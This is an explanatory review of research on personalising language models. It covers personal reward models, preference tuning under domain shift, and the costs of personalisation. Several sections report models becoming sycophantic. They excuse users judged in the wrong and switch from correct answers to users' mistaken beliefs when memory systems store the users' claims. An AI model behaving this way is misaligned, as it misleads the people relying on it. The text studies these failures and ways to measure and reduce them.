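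On PRISM, the method was the most accurate with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 examples per new user. Its lead over PAL, the next best, was largest with one example, at 1.9 points. It also needs no fitting for a new user. Once the language model has read the examples, the method computes the user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights, including LoRe.

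With all the available examples, it beat the shared model on new users by 4.6 points for the most varied simulated users, but by only 1.4 on PRISM and 2.0 on the larger version of TL;DR. Calibration improved more than accuracy on PRISM, with error falling from 0.084 to 0.027, but it did not improve on the larger version of TL;DR.

The small gains on real people match those from giving a model 20 other reviews by the same Amazon reviewer. People do not always make the same choice twice, so it is hard to say how much more these methods could improve. They also all assume that a person's preferences stay the same over time.

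A person's ordinary writing might make comparisons unnecessary. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a ranking model that needs no labelled pairs from a user and selects texts about as well as VPL, the best of the personal reward models it was tested against. But the paper measured this with ROUGE, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

### From one kind of text to another

A reward model may also have to apply familiar preferences to unfamiliar kinds of text. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that held-out comparisons from the training domain do not test whether it can.

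Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested the language models that result from preference training. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, and OLMo 3, with 7 billion. They usually fine-tuned each model on example answers first, then trained it on preferences with one of five objectives:

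- DPO applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself. An answer's score is how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began.
- KTO uses single answers marked as good or bad, with no need for pairs.
- ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning.
- PPO trains a separate reward model and then uses reinforcement learning.
- GRPO also uses reinforcement learning, but compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt.

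In the main test, the source was summaries of Reddit posts and the target was summaries of news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano judged Llama's summary to be better than one written by a person. In the first two columns of results, all the training data came from Reddit. In the third, the fine-tuning stage also included human-written news summaries, but the preferences still came from Reddit. The last column uses synthetic preferences for news.

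| Objective | Reddit | News | News, with news summaries in fine-tuning | News, with synthetic preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 57.3% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 85.2% | 38.3% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 55.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

DPO's win rate was 47 points lower on news than on Reddit, the largest gap of any objective, but news was harder to begin with. Before any of this training, Llama won 45.0% of the time on Reddit and 16.0% on news. Comparing each objective with fine-tuning alone better shows what the preferences contributed. DPO added 26 points on Reddit and only 2 on news, so almost none of its gain from the preferences carried over. KTO added 22 points on Reddit and 15 on news, while GRPO added just 3 on Reddit but 23 on news.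 PPO also did well on news, but it lowered the Reddit score by 15 points, which makes its result hard to interpret.

OLMo's results were different. ORPO transferred best, with a win rate of 54.0% on news, while GRPO reached only 42.8%. DPO performed almost equally on Reddit and news, but only because it barely improved on the untrained model in either. No objective was reliably better at carrying preferences to new text.

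Adding news summaries to the fine-tuning stage helped Llama with every objective except PPO. With DPO, the win rate on news rose from 38.3% to 68.5%, even though the preferences came only from Reddit. When Llama was fine-tuned on news first, fine-tuning it on Reddit before applying DPO gave a win rate of 65.6%, compared with 56.8% without the Reddit step.

Another test trained models on preferences from questions for engineers and tested them on questions about cooking, both from Reddit. The gaps between the two were small, which Karouzos and colleagues take as a sign that helpfulness transfers easily. But Llama's results suggest that there was little improvement to transfer. The untrained model won 61.4% of its comparisons on cooking, and after training on the engineering preferences it won between 58% and 62%, depending on the objective.

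The judge may also have missed some failures. One model trained on engineering answers said the vegetables under a roast turkey were mainly there to manage fat and prevent fires. A cook would probably talk about the gravy, but Karouzos and colleagues say that automated judges often score such answers as helpful. On these questions, the judge agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

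### Synthetic preferences for the new text

The largest gains came from pseudo-labelling. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 wrote an answer to each target prompt, and Karouzos and colleagues treated it as better than the human-written one in the dataset, without having anyone compare the two. With these synthetic pairs, five of the six rows in the table reach 78% or more on news, and the choice of objective matters much less, except for PPO. On cooking questions, Llama's win rate rose to about 75% with most objectives.

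These figures probably overstate how well the method teaches people's preferences. It trains the model to prefer a larger model's answers to human ones, and another language model then judges whether the trained model's answers beat the human ones. Llama also mainly learned to write like a stronger model, so much of its gain has little to do with news. After fine-tuning on the larger model's news summaries alone, it won 95.7% of the time on Reddit, compared with 59.6% after fine-tuning on Reddit itself.

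That can still be useful, and it takes relatively little data. A tenth of the synthetic set, about 29,000 articles, gave nearly the same results on news as the full set.

In a safety test, the model learned from answers about cybercrime and then responded to requests about violence. An automatic filter passed 32.9% of Llama's responses before training and 95.5% after KTO with synthetic preferences. A model that refused every request would also pass, so this doesn't show that the responses were useful.

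*PerSPL* (2026) applies pseudo-labelling to individual users. It starts with a few comparisons from each user, then labels a shared pool of other answers separately for each one, so the same answer can be labelled good for one user and bad for another. This avoids applying one model's preferences to everyone, but mistakes in the first estimate of a user's preferences can end up in the labels.

### The cost in variety

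Pseudo-labelling made Llama's summaries much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues had each version of the model summarise the same article 16 times and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, with 0 meaning that they all say the same thing. The versions trained on Reddit preferences with DPO and ORPO scored 0.23 and 0.32. With synthetic preferences, scores fell to about 0.07 for all the objectives that don't use reinforcement learning, and the wording also became more uniform.

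This may not matter much for news summaries, since most readers want one accurate summary and the 16 versions also contradicted each other less often. Karouzos and colleagues recommend synthetic preferences when reliability is the priority, and either reinforcement learning or a mixture of source and target examples when variety is the priority.

The loss of variety matters more for personalisation, because best-of-N sampling can suit an answer to a person only if the candidates differ in ways that person cares about. If a model writes nearly the same answer every time, even a perfect personal reward model has almost nothing to choose from. When Lee and colleagues tested their reward model with best-of-N sampling, they asked GPT-5 mini for eight answers in eight different styles.

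## What goes wrong after a model has been fitted to a user?

A personalised model can bring up personal details where they don't belong, agree with the user too readily, apply preferences that no longer fit, and expose private information. Personalisation may also bring little benefit. In a recent test with real people, answers that used stored memories were no more popular overall than answers that didn't.

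### Do people prefer personalised answers?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories, then compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. The same model wrote both answers, one with nine of the person's stored memories in its prompt and one without. The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories.

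| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People liked the answers less as the prompt encouraged more personalisation, but their preferences also varied by model. With the middle instruction, they preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories by 48.1% to 36.5% and GPT-5.2's by 44.1% to 34.9%, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memories by 59.5% to 30.7%.

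The test questions were unrepresentative because an automated screen picked, from each person's 100 recent questions, the 15 for which memories changed the answer most. Participants' choices were also inconsistent. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

Automated judges chose the personalised answers substantially more often than the users did, which is a reason for caution about studies that use a language model to rate how well an answer suits someone, including several of the adapter studies described earlier. The paper's own reward model accounts for whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. It predicted 72.8% of new participants' strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. A developer could use the reward model to choose between a personalised answer and a plain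 one, but would have to generate both.

A larger trial also found little benefit. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot with access to their earlier sessions, some used one with access to their answers to a long survey, and the rest used one with no personal information. People clearly noticed the personalisation but did not rate the personalised chatbots as more useful or competent. Personalisation may work better through fine-tuning. Akbulut and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which users preferred models fine-tuned on preference data to both unpersonalised models and models with personal information in the prompt.

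### Personal details where they don't belong

Over-personalisation means giving stored facts about a user too much weight. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) shows that the same fact can deserve very different weight from one request to the next. In its examples, a user's taste for Sichuan food is irrelevant when they ask about the weather but may be useful when they order dinner. If the user is vegetarian, the order has to be vegetarian.

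Part of the problem is the software that retrieves memories. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that memory systems return memories even when none are relevant. The model then gives those memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Without a memory system, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for leaving out personal details when questions were unrelated to the user's interests. With each of four memory systems, it scored between 38.0 and 77.6. The questions were synthetic, and the histories came from an existing set of long dialogues.

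Newer models vary widely in how much they make unnecessary personal references. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without a user profile. On a similar scale, where 100 means no unnecessary personal references, GPT-5.4 mini scored 97.3 with a profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7. All three scored above 99 without one. Retrieved memories alone did little harm in this test, probably because the software first checked whether a question called for any. Some profiles came from real Reddit users, but the memories were synthetic.

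Irrelevant details can also make answers wrong. In the same study, adding a profile lowered accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and exam questions by up to 4.3%, even though the right answers did not depend on the user. Profiles also narrowed the models' advice. With a profile, GPT-5.4 mini mentioned 46.9% of the options that would have been useful to the user, down from 86.5% without one. Users cannot see which options the model left out, though some may want a shorter list.

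Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, looked at how a history causes factual errors. They blame personalisation for an error only if the model answers correctly without the history. Let h be the model's features at one layer without the history and h′ its features with it. The history's effect is then

v = h′ − h

Sun and colleagues argue that v overlaps with the features the model uses to recall facts, so adding a history can push the model towards a different answer. They found that histories changed the features more when the answer was false than when it was true. This correlation supports their explanation but does not prove it.

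In a simulation, small language models played students and asked larger models, which played teachers, about facts the students did not know. The students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had a user's history. Real students might notice an odd answer or check it elsewhere, so the effect on people could be smaller.

The simplest remedy is to make the model decide whether it needs personal information before it answers. When Wang and colleagues did this with both a profile and memories in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 21.5 to 81.0. The step helped less with the narrowing of advice, where the share of useful options that GPT-5.4 mini mentioned rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%.

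Filtering or compressing the retrieved memories can reduce over-personalisation but also make the system worse at recalling facts about the user. In Hu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o mini, the methods that reduced over-personalisation most, by up to 20.0%, often worsened recall, by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved recall reduced over-personalisation by at most 6.7%.

Sun and colleagues' remedy adjusts the model's internal features. A small classifier uses h′ to estimate the risk that the history is distorting a fact. If the risk is high, the method subtracts v, which restores the features the model would have had without the history. Otherwise it makes a smaller adjustment, which can strengthen the history's influence if the answer seems to depend on it. On average, this raised a combined score for factual and personal questions by more than 50%. Users of most commercial models cannot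 apply the method because it requires access to the internal features.

These tests don't show that personalisation is a net loss, since some questions, such as what to cook for a vegetarian user, need personal information. The gain depends on how well the system recognises such questions.

### Agreeing with the user too much

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how much of it comes from personal context. They collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students, who made an average of 90 requests each. They asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's context. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, so an answer counted as sycophantic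 if it suggested that the person was not at fault.

The table shows how often this happened without context, and the change in percentage points when the model had either the student's full conversations or a short memory profile extracted from them.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
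| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information in it. Some of the effect is unrelated to the user, since long synthetic conversations with no personal details raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

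The contexts were real, but the conflicts were not the students' own. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time. GPT-5.1's result shows that personal context does not always make a model more sycophantic, although GPT-5.1 still failed to suggest any fault in 41% of cases.

The content of a profile also affects the model's responses. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite side. Making the model reflect before answering helped only partly. On a scale where 100 means no sycophancy, reflection raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.4 to 21.0, compared with 55.1 when the model had no personal information.

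Memory systems can add to the problem by storing what the user said and discarding the model's corrections. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a related question and counted how often a model switched from its original correct answer to the user's wrong one. GPT-5.2 did this on 5.7% of the moral questions with the full conversation in its prompt, and on 41.2% with notes from Mem0, a popular memory system. On science and medicine, the figures were only 1.1% and 3.5%.

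Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tried three changes to Mem0. The last column shows accuracy on a separate test of recalling facts from long conversations.

| Version | Switched, science and medicine | Switched, moral questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes from both sides of the conversation | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
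| Summary of both sides in place of notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as Mem0's notes, so storing more text does not explain why they helped. Bensal and colleagues expect the summaries to work less well over time, because their version cannot reconcile new information with old summaries. The second-best method labels the model's messages as the user's, so the notes can attribute the model's corrections to the user.

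When the simulated user accepted a correction, the rate of switching on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Memories of a user's correct beliefs could also turn a model's wrong answers into right ones, so whether remembering a user's beliefs helps overall depends on how often the user is right.

### A new topic

A person's preferences on one topic may reveal little about their preferences on another. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) removed all leisure events from records of real people's daily lives. Three sizes of GPT-5 then scored 12.8 points lower on average on questions about leisure, so the rest of the record did not make up for the missing events.

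Training on someone's past texts can make the problem worse if the model learns the subject matter along with their preferences. *MIRROR* (2026) reports that conventional fine-tuning methods for personalisation performed much worse on unseen writing tasks.

*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on HiCUPID, the assistant conversations used earlier to test LatentPersonal. The team trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on some topics, then gave it five examples from each user on a new topic. The table shows how often an automated evaluator preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The averages for the five new topics, which included politics, music and food, are calculated from the individual results.

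| Method | Familiar topics | New topics | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.6% | 27.9% | 14.7 |
| OPPU, one adapter per user | 69.3% | 50.5% | 18.8 |
| DEP, learned prompts | 68.8% | 57.4% | 11.4 |
| PROPER, personalised adapters | 76.3% | 63.4% | 12.9 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 79.4% | 73.2% | 6.2 |

The paper reports that the new method lost 5.98 points, 47.9% less than DEP, but its results for the five topics imply a loss of 6.2 points, or 46% less. OPPU lost the most but still did much better on new topics than ordinary fine-tuning, so personalisation still helped overall. Some of the losses may also be because the new topics were harder for every method.

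Like Meta Reward Modeling, the new method begins from a learned starting point, here adapter weights that worked well across many users and topics. It then minimises

error on the K examples + (1/K)(1 + αH) × D

where D measures how far the adapter has moved from its starting point, H is the model's uncertainty about the examples, from 0 to 1, and α is a constant. With α = 1 and H = 0.5, the penalty on movement has a weight of 1.5 after one example and 0.3 after five. The adapter therefore changes little until there is enough evidence.

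The method also describes the user's lasting preferences in words and represents the topic's conventions separately, as learned vectors in the prompt. The user description alone scored 59.3% on new topics. Adding the topic vectors raised the score to 63.4%, adding an adapter with a learned starting point raised it to 68.4%, and adding the penalty raised it to 73.2%. An automated evaluator chose the winners, so these results do not show that users would notice the difference.

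### A change of mind

A profile can also go out of date. If someone who used to like short answers now wants detailed ones, a profile based on their old messages will still favor short answers. One remedy is to keep updating the profile from the person's new messages.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do this without asking for ratings. Suppose a user wants a yes-or-no answer, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. The training signal for a token is

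log [P(token, given the complaint) / P(token, without it)]

If the complaint lowers the probability of the first word of the explanation from 60% to 10%, the signal is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, and training makes that word less likely. An unrelated follow-up barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

In one test, a simulated user wanted concise, casual summaries. After 50 interactions, the evaluator preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. In another test, the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, and the model quickly unlearned the old preference. When the preferences were compatible, a model learned three in turn over 1,500 interactions and kept the earlier ones.

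These results show that the method can follow a change of preference when the feedback is clear. However, language models played the users and judged the answers in all the personalisation tests. Real people are less consistent and often leave without saying what was wrong. In a separate experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on real conversations, but they pooled these from many people to improve one shared model. They also warn that a user could gradually train a personal model to behave unsafely.

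### What histories and adapters can reveal

A stored history is a privacy risk even if nobody attacks the system, because the model may include sensitive information in the wrong setting, such as a note about someone's health in a draft email to a colleague. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests for this, and for whether a system still uses information that the user has asked it to remove.

A chatbot's memory may also lead people to reveal more. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions disclosed an average of 3.34 pieces of personal information per conversation, compared with 3.04 for people whose chatbot had no personal information. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though disclosures also rose faster over the five days in the memory group. People in that group did not report sharing more, so they may not have noticed.

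An adapter can leak information about its training data even though it contains no readable messages. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a piece of text tries to find out whether it was in that data. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to texts they were trained on. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that comparing an adapted model with the original pretrained one makes the attack more effective, because the comparison helps separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining. Many pretrained models are public, so an attacker can often make this comparison.

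*LoRA-Leak* tested four defences, and only two reduced the risk while keeping the model useful: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers out of fine-tuning. The attacks targeted ordinary fine-tuning datasets, so they don't show how much an adapter built from one person's messages would reveal. A personal adapter might reveal more because it trains on so few texts, or less if training is very short.

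Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee by limiting how much any one training record can change the LoRA weights at each step, then adding random noise. Including a record can then multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small probability of failure. *Leaky Students* (2026) tests LoRA with ε = 8, which makes the limit about 2,981. This guarantee is loose, but the noise may protect records much better in practice than the limit implies.

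Protecting single records is less useful for a personal adapter, because all the records come from the same person. The protection can hide whether one message was in the training data, but not a habit or an illness that comes up in many messages. Keeping the history and the adapter on the owner's phone, as Augenstein and colleagues' design allows, avoids storing them on a company's server, but the model can still put private details into a message that the owner then sends.
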